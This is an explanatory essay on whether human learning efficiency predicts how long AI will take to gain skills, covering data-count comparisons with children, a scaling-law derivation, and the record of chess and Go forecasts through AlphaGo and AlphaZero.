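# Human learning efficiency as a predictor of AI limits: the track record

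## What is the argument from human learning efficiency?

The argument from human learning efficiency is that artificial intelligence (AI) must be a long way from having a human skill if it needs far more examples than people do to learn it. People learn many skills from a small number of examples, and machines usually need far more. A common version of the argument concerns driving. A teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours. Waymo's robotaxis had logged millions of hours by August 2025 and were still working up to highways and snow, according to a blog post from that month, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). People who make this argument conclude that fully self-driving cars must be far off.

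Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The efficiency argument is that because people learn a skill from few examples and machines do not, AI is far from having that skill. Some writers treat sample efficiency as the core of intelligence, and the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in nearly those terms. *35 Thoughts* questions whether sample efficiency is a single thing. Learning to drive, working out the rule of a puzzle from two examples and settling into a new job may have little in common. If so, a gap in one skill is weak evidence of a gap in another, and sample efficiency has to be measured separately for each skill.

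### How the machines learn

Most of these machines are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units and loosely modelled on the brain. A network's parameters are its learned numbers, mainly the strengths of the connections between units. Training adjusts the parameters, example after example, to reduce the network's errors.

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting the next token. A token is a unit of text, such as a word or part of a word. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which it splits into "un", "believe" and "able". The model learns in stages. In pretraining, the first and most general stage, it predicts next or missing words across a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) puts the number of examples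 in the billions or trillions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller data set to improve it at a particular task.

A trained model can also learn a task from instructions or examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. A leading model can read the documentation of an unfamiliar programming tool once and then use the tool correctly, as the 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out.

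Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward when the result is good, and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward. In self-play, a program generates its own practice by playing against itself. This suits board games, where the rules determine who won.

### What to count, and from when

The size of the gap depends on the unit of measurement, and the most direct unit is the number of examples. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) used the Number Game, in which a learner gets one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which other numbers fit it. People generalised from a single number to a rule or to similar numbers, much as an ideal statistical reasoner would. Given one number, the GPT model tested rarely generalised beyond it, and it came closer to the ideal only when given several.

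Comparisons of language learning usually count words. A child has encountered perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while a small model in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) needed about 300 billion tokens to reach 74% on a grammar test. The paper treats this comparison as rough, since children learn from people who talk to them, in a world they can see and touch. But if we count bits of information instead, the child receives more than the model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a twelve-year-old's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a leading model of 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), doubts that this extra information explains much of the gap in learning efficiency, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else.

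Games add two more units. The first is action efficiency, used in some tests of unfamiliar games, which measures how few moves a player needs to work out and finish the game, compared with people. It ignores how long the player thinks between moves. The second is the number of games a program plays against itself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, played about 40 million. If 100 of these would have been enough to learn the rules, and the rest could have run inside the program's own model of the game, it is unclear whether the right count is 100 or 40 million. A reader who raised this puzzle in reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* found the smaller number interesting but still cared about the larger one.

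The starting point can matter as much as the unit. A learner driver arrives with prior knowledge, which is whatever a learner brings to a task from evolution, earlier life or earlier training. If the robotaxis' figure is two million hours, it is 20,000 times the 100 hours a person spends in lessons, but only about 21 times the roughly 93,000 hours a person is awake between birth and a sixteenth birthday. The second ratio probably understates the gap, because most of those waking hours have little to do with driving. Patel, who also counts the data of Waymo's rival Tesla, still gets a gap of at least a thousandfold with the sixteen years included.

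*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment on how much prior knowledge helps people learn. Dubey and colleagues disguised the things that players normally recognise in a simple platform video game, such as ladders, keys and monsters. When they masked the main visual cues about objects together, people took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under two. A learning program tested on a smaller game of the same kind barely slowed down under most of the changes, because it had never used that knowledge. So people's apparently fast learning comes partly from what they learned earlier.

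That may not be the whole explanation. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, replied to the essay by imagining a general-purpose learning program that, to match a human learner's experience, gets the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes argues that no existing program would become a competent driver this way, since otherwise someone would have done it, as it would be much easier than Waymo's approach. Nobody has run the test, so he is inferring this from what companies have not built. The essay's author conceded that some ideas are still missing, and added that a program able to learn this way might be too big for a car's computer.

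The comparison also depends on when we start counting the machine's learning. A language model that picks up a new notation from one example is about as quick as a person if we count from the end of pretraining, but it needed trillions of tokens to reach that point. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* also suggests that examples in the input may only help a model recall ideas from its training, without teaching it anything new.

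### The four claims

Set out in full, the efficiency argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Gap claim.** Machines now need much more data than people to learn the skill.
2. **Persistence claim.** The gap will not close soon.
3. **Necessity claim.** To have the skill, a machine must learn about as efficiently as a person.
4. **Delay claim (the conclusion).** Machines will lack the skill for a long time.

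The conclusion follows from the premises. If a machine must learn efficiently to have the skill, and machines do not learn efficiently now and will not soon, then machines will not have the skill soon. But people who use the argument often state only the gap claim, which is the easiest to check. This leaves out the necessity claim, without which the other premises give no reason to expect a delay.

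Suppose a program needs a thousand times as many games as a grandmaster to play equally well, but can get through that many in a week. It will play like a grandmaster by the end of the week. In this case the gap claim is true, the persistence claim may be true, and the delay claim is false. Patel makes the commercial version of this point. Nobody would train a human programmer who had to read every public code repository before becoming competent, but a company can do the equivalent with a model because it pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* goes further and argues that even if machines needed 100 times as much data as people indefinitely, rapid automation of jobs could still happen.

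The necessity claim looks much stronger for some skills. *35 Thoughts* notes that when a model learns by attempting tasks, each success or failure yields roughly one bit of information. That is workable when an attempt takes seconds, but a month-long project yields only about one bit a month. The claim also looks stronger for work that changes faster than anyone can retrain a model to do it. So the claim needs a separate assessment for each skill, and its failure in a game that a model can practice quickly is poor evidence about work where practice is slow.

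A skill can also arrive late for reasons unrelated to learning, such as regulation or the price of hardware, so a long wait is consistent with the delay claim but doesn't show that the premises were right.

Patel's forecasts show that someone can firmly hold the gap claim and reject the delay claim, though they don't prove the delay claim false. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics and seemed likely to do the same in AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still held the gap claim, naming the speed at which people master new video games as a key difference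 between them and current AI. He has given up the persistence claim as well as the delay claim, since he expects automated research to produce systems that are capable in the general way people are.

### Scoring an old claim

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) set a good precedent for analysing old predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which examines five of them. They begin by extracting a claim that could turn out false, even from authors who did not mean to predict anything. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of certain statements about itself. From this, they extract the testable claim that "self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". The extracted claim should be neither stronger nor weaker than the most reasonable reading of the original.

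Next they look for hidden assumptions, including ones the author never noticed, to narrow a broad dispute to the point where the two sides disagree. The necessity claim is one such assumption. They also judge only what the author wrote at the time, because hindsight makes outcomes look obvious and people remember their own forecasts as better than they were.

Armstrong and colleagues' assessment of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus shows the value of judging each part of a prediction separately. In his 1965 paper *Alchemy and AI*, Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the day would fade and that the ambiguity of human language would give computers great trouble. Armstrong and colleagues say he was right about both. He also suggested that digital computers might be close to the limit of what they could do, which was wrong. Dreyfus later said he had never called AI's achievements impossible,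 but they set this aside because the 1965 text strongly suggests that he thought progress had a limit.

The choice of judge also matters. Armstrong and colleagues divided the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to assess them. The volunteers made 531 assessments and rated the statement true or weakly true in 42% of them. A review that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct.

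To apply the method to the efficiency argument, a scorer records what the author said, who the author was, when the statement appeared and whether it carried a date. The scorer then judges separately whether each of the four claims held, failed or remains open. A prediction such as "not for a long time" sets no deadline, so the scorer can only note how many years passed before machines had the skill. If the author left out a premise, the scorer can supply it to make sense of the reasoning, but should not credit or blame the author for it.

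*35 Thoughts* uses the driving example to claim that AI learns less efficiently than people. It does not claim that AI must close this gap, and only asks whether other strengths of language models, such as their breadth of knowledge, could make up for slow learning. It gives no date for self-driving cars and does not predict that cars will never drive themselves, so citing it as a failed prediction of that kind would be a mistake.

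That mistake is easy to make because a claim about a skill can sound like a claim about a way of learning. A machine that drives well after far more than 20 hours of training disproves "AI cannot drive" but not "AI cannot learn to drive in 20 hours." Forecasting surveys have asked about both kinds of claim. The list in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* includes beating the best StarCraft players by any means and beating the best Go players after playing no more games than those players had.

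Even when forecasts are scored carefully, the sample is biased, because people quote the claims that failed most strikingly, and cautious forecasts that turned out about right rarely become famous. This distorts the record of both pessimistic and optimistic forecasts. Failed optimism has famous examples too, and Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had encountered the view that AI is repeatedly over-hyped.

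Timing adds a subtler bias. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier found that predictions old enough to have failed looked much like the rest, and inferred that recent predictions were probably flawed in similar ways. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference because of a selection effect. A forecast made in 1990 can already have failed if it was for 2000, but not if it was for 2050. Claims that a skill will take machines a long time, without giving a date, have a similar problem. We know how long the wait was only once a machine has the skill, so claims about skills that machines still lack tend to stay open, and those waits may turn out to be the longest. A collection of settled cases will therefore lean towards skills that machines now have, and its share of failures will probably overstate how often the argument goes wrong.

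## How much less data do people need than machines?

People learn language from roughly 100,000 to a million times fewer words than a leading model trains on. The word counts are not very controversial, but people disagree about what else to count, such as everything a child sees and whatever evolution supplied before birth.

### Counting words

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated that a child surrounded by talk hears up to about a million words a month, and a child in a quiet home about a tenth of that. By age 20 this adds up to between 30 million and 200 million words, and a keen reader may reach 400 million. The usual figure of 100 million words by age 12 or 13 is towards the top of the range. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour and gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood.

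Frank compared people with GPT-3, which trained on 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, which trained on about a trillion. He found that the models received between a thousand and a hundred thousand times more data than people do. Training sets have grown a lot since then. The 2026 LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists open models trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, and Patel puts leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions.

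The model was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which is 100,000 times as much language as Frank's keen reader has had, 200,000 times as much as Patel's adult, and over a million times as much as a 20-year-old who heard little. Patel describes the gap as "close to a million fold", but that would require a training set of about 200 trillion tokens. The gap in words has widened since GPT-3 while models have become far more capable, so its size is a poor guide to what a model can do.

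These numbers also measure how much data each learner received, which may differ from how much it needed. A language model learns far more facts than any one person knows, so its training set overstates the data it needs for a single skill. Children may also need less data than they get. Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

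### Counting what a child sees

Words are a small part of a child's experience. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, roughly estimated how much visual data a child receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. LeCun assumed that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, which gives roughly 10^15 bytes in four years. He put a language model's training text at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. On these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model.

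The figure of 20 million bytes a second comes from multiplying two million nerve fibres by 10 bytes (80 bits) a second each. The LessWrong essay argues that this rate per fibre is about eight times too high. It relies on *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), which estimated that a human retina, with about a million output cells, sends data at roughly the rate of an Ethernet connection. The essay takes that to be 10 million bits a second, or about 10 bits a second per fibre.

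The essay also changes several other inputs. The table applies the essay's changes one at a time, each on top of the ones above it.

| Change | Visual data as a multiple of text |
|---|---|
| LeCun's figures, age four | 58 |
| 10 bits per second per fibre, not 80 | 7 |
| Two eyes count as 1.2, because their views overlap | 4.3 |
| 40 trillion tokens of text, not 10 trillion | 1.1 |
| 4 bits of information per token, not 16 bits of storage | 4.3 |
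| Age 12, not age four | 15 |

Text is fairly predictable, so a token that takes 16 bits to store carries only about 4 bits of information. The retinal estimate already measures information, so counting 4 bits per token makes the two estimates comparable. LeCun has since lowered his own ratio. He now puts a four-year-old's visual data and all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

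The final figure of 15 is still very uncertain. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports 13 to 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea pig cells, but only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light. *The restless brain* reports that a million bits a second leave the retina, but only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. At a million bits a second, the 12-year-old and the model have had about the same amount of data, while at 10,000 the model has had about 80 times as much.

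The independent writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw sensory bitrate meaningless because most of the input is so predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory data up to adulthood is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have had 400 times as much data as a person.

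### Growing up without sight or hearing

Patel and Byrnes both argue that visual data doesn't explain why people need so few words, because people born blind don't learn much worse than others. Byrnes, who puts vision at more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, says that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as competent as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading reach full general intelligence with far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Gwern is more guarded, saying that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks but that their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) often remains normal.

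This is good evidence that people don't need a vast stream of images to become intelligent. It is weaker evidence that they don't need much sensory experience in general, because a blind child still hears, touches things, moves about and talks to people. How much weaker depends on how much data the other senses carry, which is also uncertain. Byrnes's figure would leave a blind child with under 1% of the usual data, but the LessWrong essay guesses that the other senses together carry about as much as vision. On the essay's figures, a blind child still receives more information than a model gets from text.

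### Evolution as pretraining

Another objection is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain, so it may be unfair to compare a child with a network whose parameters start out random.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a leading model. The genome actually holds only about 0.75 gigabytes, since it has about 3 billion base pairs and each can take one of four values, or 2 bits. This strengthens his argument. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Even if the whole genome described only synapses, it would have one bit for about every 17,000 of them.

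So evolution can't have passed on anything like a full set of learned connection strengths, but it could have passed on a good starting point and a good way of learning. Patel himself suggests that evolution found the brain's settings for learning and its loss functions, the goals that learning works towards. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes building AI in a similar way. A slow outer process, like evolution, would set the learner's initial state and the rules by which it switches between watching and acting, and the learner would learn the rest within its lifetime.

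The genome's size limits how much information evolution could have encoded in it, but even a short inherited rule can save a great deal of data. Frank cites the theory that infants have built-in "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, perhaps through patterns of brain wiring. Nobody knows how much of the data gap such a head start explains.

### Taking away what people already know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much different kinds of prior knowledge help people play a platform game in which they must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. The researchers made versions with the same layout and rules but different graphics, and recruited 120 people online to play each one.

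Players finished the original game in 1.8 minutes on average. Replacing the ladders, key, door and dangers with plain coloured blocks raised this to 4.3 minutes, and adding decoy blocks to make the real objects stand out less raised it to 7.7 minutes. When background textures hid which surfaces players could stand on or climb, the average was 4.7 minutes, or 7.6 minutes if matching platforms and ladders also stopped looking alike. With all of these cues hidden, players averaged 20 minutes and 40 deaths, and moved around almost at random. Many players gave up on this version, and the researchers raised the pay to encourage people to continue, so the average may understate how hard it was.

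Specific assumptions, such as that keys open doors, helped, but general ones helped more, such as that anything distinct is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Infants seem to acquire the general ones first. They have a basic notion of objects by about two months and group similar things by three to five months.

No learning program of the time could finish this game, so there is no machine time to compare with the human increase from under 2 minutes to 20. Dubey and colleagues compared people and a program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 inputs (key presses) with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the familiar cues removed. A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million either way. Removing the cues therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If people had slowed down elevenfold,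 as they did on the larger game, they would still have needed about 120 times fewer inputs than the program.

Some of that remaining advantage also comes from prior knowledge, because players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. The researchers made one more version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. So the experiment can't show whether people would still have an advantage from a better learning method once all prior knowledge was removed.

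### Comparing like with like

A fairer test would give the machine prior knowledge first, then measure how much more data it needs to learn something new. Patel argues that models still do badly by this measure. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times in training.

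This is better evidence for the gap claim than the trillions of tokens in pretraining, because the model has already acquired general knowledge. But it reflects how much data companies choose to use, and they have little reason to use less while more data still pays for itself. The LessWrong essay gives an example from pretraining. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much text, but fresh text has usually been cheaper.

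Byrnes's imagined learner driver, with 18 years of general experience and then 30 hours in a car, is the same kind of test. He rejects the idea that an algorithm able to pass it already exists but is too expensive or too big for a car. The essay's author guessed in reply that there was a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns games, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. It would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current car computer. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, which is roughly a fifth of a 16-year-old's waking life but almost 600 times Byrnes's 30 hours. So although the essay's author thinks most of the gap dissolves, the reply doesn't claim that a known method could match the learner driver's 30 hours.

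Other results are more favourable to machines. Gwern thinks neural networks learn about as well as people or animals from small amounts of data when the comparison is narrow and fair. Examples include a model learning an unfamiliar language from a book and a network compared with chickens raised in virtual reality. Gwern still considers it an unsolved puzzle why pretraining needs such an enormous amount of data.

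### Would larger models close the gap?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain may be much larger than any model. Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, compared with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Perhaps the gap in data efficiency would close if models grew to the size of a brain.

We can test this with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built using their results:

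L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

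The computing needed for training is about 6 × N × D operations. With a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less data. This lowers the size term by about α% of its value and raises the data term by about β% of its value. A compute-optimal model, one that gets the lowest loss for its budget, is at the point where these two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now make the model infinitely large. The size term disappears, so the model can reach the same loss with less data, D′, as long as the new data term equals the old sum:

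B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving depends only on the two exponents, so it is the same for a compute-optimal model of any size. Hoffmann and colleagues printed α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found the more precise values 0.3392 and 0.2849 in the source files of Hoffmann's paper, which give a saving of about 8.5 times. They then refitted the formula to 240 data points reconstructed from one of that paper's charts and got 0.3478 and 0.3658, which give a saving of about 7.1 times.

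The second pair of constants is more trustworthy. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. Their constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but they trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their two other methods. The refitted constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found Hoffmann and colleagues' practical guidance sound. The choice of constants makes little difference to the argument.

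Patel's version of this argument gives "a factor of ~10", which is close. An infinitely large model would reduce a 200,000-fold gap in words to about 28,000-fold, a factor of about 7. With the refitted constants, growing from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would shrink the gap only about fourfold.

The result assumes a compute-optimal model, but many models aren't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more data than the optimum because it is cheaper to run. Such a model would gain more from extra size. If it used ten times the optimal amount of data for its size, an infinitely large model could match it with about 29 times less data. The gap between machines and people would still be several thousandfold.

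### What this says about brains

Patel concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". If the formula holds, the derivation does show that making today's models bigger and training them in the same way would not bring their need for data down to a human level. But it doesn't show what makes people different. Possible explanations include a better learning rule, a head start from evolution and a child's freedom to choose what to explore, and the formula has no term for any of them.

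Applying the formula to the brain also means extrapolating far beyond the models it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further they went beyond the computing budgets used to fit it. The brain also gets very little data for its size, with about one word heard for every 500,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for the five models with the least data for their size, all with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and left them out of the main fit. Those models did unusually badly, so they provide no evidence that huge models with little data have an advantage the formula misses. But they were trained in the standard way, and the brain may learn differently.

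Another problem is that the derivation holds next-token loss fixed, but people never reach a model's loss on that task. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to have been better than people at predicting the next token, while doing much worse than them on most other tests. A reader made a similar objection in the comments on Dwarkesh Patel's site. The remaining 28,000-fold gap is therefore between two learners that are good at different things, so it doesn't measure how much better the brain learns.

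Another reader pointed out that skill doesn't improve smoothly as loss falls. A small drop in loss could make a model learn much faster from examples in its input. The formula can't rule that out, because it predicts only how well a model will guess the next token.

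## Did the argument hold for chess and Go?

Chess and Go make good first cases because a match against a champion shows when a machine has the skill. The efficiency argument produced a famous forecast about Go that failed. The best-known early argument about chess concerns how few positions people examine before they move, and has little to do with how many games they need to learn from.

### Dreyfus on chess

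In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus (1965) pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that no program could yet play even amateur chess. A program Simon had helped write had lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice.

Dreyfus thought the programs lacked a human way of choosing what to look at. His example was a player thinking aloud, who noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through possible attacks on it. Dreyfus said the player had first "zeroed in" on the rook. He called the second step "counting out" and granted that computers could do it. Simon and his colleagues had themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus argued that the player couldn't have found the rook by checking every piece in turn,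 and that cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to it. A program that can only count out soon runs out of time, because the possible continuations multiply with every move it looks ahead.

Dreyfus classed chess and Go together as activities that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent", and thought significant progress would require an entirely different kind of computer. But he set no date and did not claim that machines would never beat a champion. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he called it an empirical question how far programs could get in this area before they needed human-style judgement. Some readers seem to have taken him to mean something blunter. Papert's hostile reply from MIT, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess".

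IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. It analysed some 200 million positions a second, according to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), which put the total for a fast chess program at up to 50 or 60 billion per turn. That is at least 500 million times as many as a person considers. So Dreyfus was right that Simon's timetable was much too short, and probably right about how people play. He was wrong about how far a digital computer could get without playing that way. Programmers had in fact tried the human way first. They turned to heavy search because programs couldn't learn and apply enough strategic knowledge, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*

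Deep Blue doesn't test the efficiency argument, which is about learning, because its strength came mainly from search, plus some chess knowledge that its programmers built in. But Dreyfus's reasoning was similar to the efficiency argument. Both conclude that machines must be far from having a skill because they need vastly more of some resource than people do. Dreyfus's reasoning failed because a fast enough machine could do vastly more search.

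### A hundred years for Go

Deep Blue's method didn't carry over to Go. A Go player has about 200 legal moves on an average turn, compared with about 35 in chess. The New York Times calculated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move. Even then, it would have difficulty evaluating positions, because a single stone can reverse the situation in Go. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead.

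In the same article, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He added that it might take even longer, and that a reasonably intelligent person who took up the game could beat every existing program within a few months. This is close to a pure case of the efficiency argument, which holds that because a person quickly learns what machines can't do after years of work, machines must be a very long way off. Hut was talking to a reporter and may have had other reasons, such as the size of the search.

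However, Hut was comparing a few months of human study with years of human programming, which is not quite a comparison between two learners. The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the day, relied on about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas that its programmer had supplied.

In a 2006 Taipei Times article, Bob Myers, who ran a Go website, estimated that judging a Go position was at best 100 times slower than judging a chess position, and that there were four times as many moves to consider at each turn. Over a long enough search, chess-style methods would therefore need about 10^27 times as much computing power for Go as for chess. That is about 90 doublings, which would take about 135 years at 18 months per doubling, so Myers expected a Go program of this kind sometime in the 22nd century.

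Myers's estimate may well be right, since it covers only programs that search the way chess programs do. But it is a poor forecast of when computers would master Go, because programmers were already changing methods. Around 2005 they began using Monte Carlo tree search, which in its simplest form plays many random games from a position and counts how many end in a win, so the program doesn't need a formula for judging the position. By 2009 one such program had beaten a top professional on a small board, and the best programs later played like strong amateurs on the full board. Jonathan Schaeffer, who co-wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, had once thought a computer wouldn't beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime, but came to find it plausible that one soon would.

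DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and then Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Even the first match surprised Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, who told Smithsonian magazine in *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* that he had expected to wait another five to ten years. HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* had predicted 2035, on the grounds that expert players can't explain their skill to programmers, but a program that learns from games doesn't need that explanation.

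Hut had predicted a hundred years, but it took 19. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," he wrote in an email for a 2016 New York Times article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that AlphaGo needed millions of examples to learn patterns that people seem to learn from a few, a claim the match did not refute.

### How self-play supplied the practice

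Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). AlphaGo first learned from 160,000 games between human experts and then, over several rounds of self-play, from the equivalent of 100 million or more. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

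1. The network starts with random parameters. Given a position, it produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows moves that look promising or that the program has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates.
3. The program chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each option. These choices are usually much stronger than the network's first guess.
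4. The game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the real results.
6. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which makes the search stronger too.

The network therefore always learns from a search that plays a little better than it does, and its opponent is always about equally strong. Nobody has to supply examples or mark the answers.

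AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The table compares the programs' practice with Lee's 50,000 games, though his total is only a rough yardstick for chess. The AlphaZero figures come from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

| Program | Game | Practice games | Training time | Multiple of Lee's total |
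|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | 100 million or more | several months | 2,000 or more |
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 98 |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | Go | 29 million | 40 days | 580 |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 420 |
| AlphaZero | chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 880 |

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero took about 45 minutes to play as many games as Lee Sedol had played in his life. AlphaZero, with 5,000 specialised chips generating its games, played that many games of chess in under 40 seconds. Both programs needed far more practice than a person, but each training run took between 9 hours and 40 days.

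The totals overstate how much practice the programs needed to pass the best people. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. If it played at a steady rate, it had completed about 2.5 million games by then, or 50 times Lee's total. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0.

Even the figure of 50 isn't a like-for-like comparison. Lee learned from teachers and books as well as from his own games, and Silver and colleagues point out that people built up their knowledge of Go over thousands of years and millions of games, while AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover all of it. On the other hand, a count of games leaves out the 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero ran before every move. The program also learned in a different order from people. It understood ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the board, only late in training, although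 they are among the first things people learn.

### Cheaper training, and chess without search

Later programs needed far less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs). KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaZero that Facebook had trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. Wu estimates that KataGo used about one-fiftieth as much computation as ELF OpenGo.

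Some of KataGo's improvement came from learning more from each game. A win or a loss is very little feedback on a long game, so KataGo also learned to predict the final score and which player would end up owning each point on the board. Without these extra targets, training took about 1.65 times as long. Another improvement was to use a quick, shallow search for most moves, which let KataGo finish more games with the same computation. It still played 4.2 million games, or 84 times Lee's total. As with training text, programmers have little reason to limit practice games that are so easy to generate, so the number played is a poor guide to the minimum needed.

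Chess shows a similar pattern. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a program from scratch in two and a half days on eight GPUs, with 3.25 million games. It reached 3,251 on an Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three-quarters of the time. Without search, it reached 1,658.

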